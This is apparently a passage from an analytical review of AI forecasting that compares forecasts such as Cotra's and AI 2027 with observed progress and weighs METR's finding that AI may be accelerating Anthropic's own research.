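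Mathematics was well ahead of the forecast. AI systems had solved the hardest olympiad problem and found results that Cotra thought were good enough for a top journal, though the write-ups may not have been. In logistics, Cotra could not confirm that any agent had organised a children's birthday party for 20 guests, and a wedding for 100 was clearly still out of reach. Agents were a little ahead of the forecast at playing and designing games, and roughly on track at making videos.

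With four months left before the December deadline, AI had probably done three of the five easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, by Cotra's scoring. Cotra's probabilities implied four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the deadline, so the overall forecast was quite good. The uneven results are some evidence that AI reasoning is a set of separate skills, but Cotra may also have misjudged the tasks' relative difficulty. Cotra adds that easily specified tasks suit AI, which could make progress look faster than it is.

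*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, was further off. According to Naam, its projected time horizons at 80% success were more than 110 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and Google, although the doubts about Naam's comparison with company data apply here too.

These cases are too few to settle much. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend tracking real-world performance over time and watching for specific events, such as agents completing several-week software projects on their own.

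### Is Anthropic progressing twice as fast?

The choice of reading matters most when someone uses a benchmark index to make forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on released and unreleased models.

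METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

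Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 instead of 1.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the last result. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. Choosing between these explanations requires a view on how much tuning raises scores, which is part of the disagreement between the two readings.

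The shape of the line is also uncertain. Mowshowitz grants that, from the public models alone, Anthropic's progress could be a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models do not fit that account. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well.

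*nostalgebraist's Shortform* questions whether AI assistance caused the acceleration. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the best scores in the industry should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had also suggested that Anthropic might be catching up.

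Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, draws much larger conclusions from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The argument treats the index as a measure of overall capability, which grows through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each had contributed half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

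$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

Cotra allows for discoveries coming 2 to 3 times faster. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work does not speed up discoveries by the same amount. In Cotra's simple model, their work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in discoveries, or 4 to 9 times. Because good ideas become harder to find, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally estimated 12. Progress could accelerate very quickly if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.

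On the narrow-puzzle reading, this calculation starts from the wrong number. Suppose AI agents have made it much cheaper to write and grade training tasks in coding and mathematics. Anthropic could then raise its index scores twice as fast without using more compute, and AI would be the cause. But the gains would be limited to the kinds of task it had trained for, and they would speed up research only where research consists of such tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out this explanation.

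METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and calls the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but has the same reservation. If Anthropic's general progress has doubled in speed, its models should also be improving about twice as fast at work such as designing evaluations or planning a wedding. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR saw evidence of that, because Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative.
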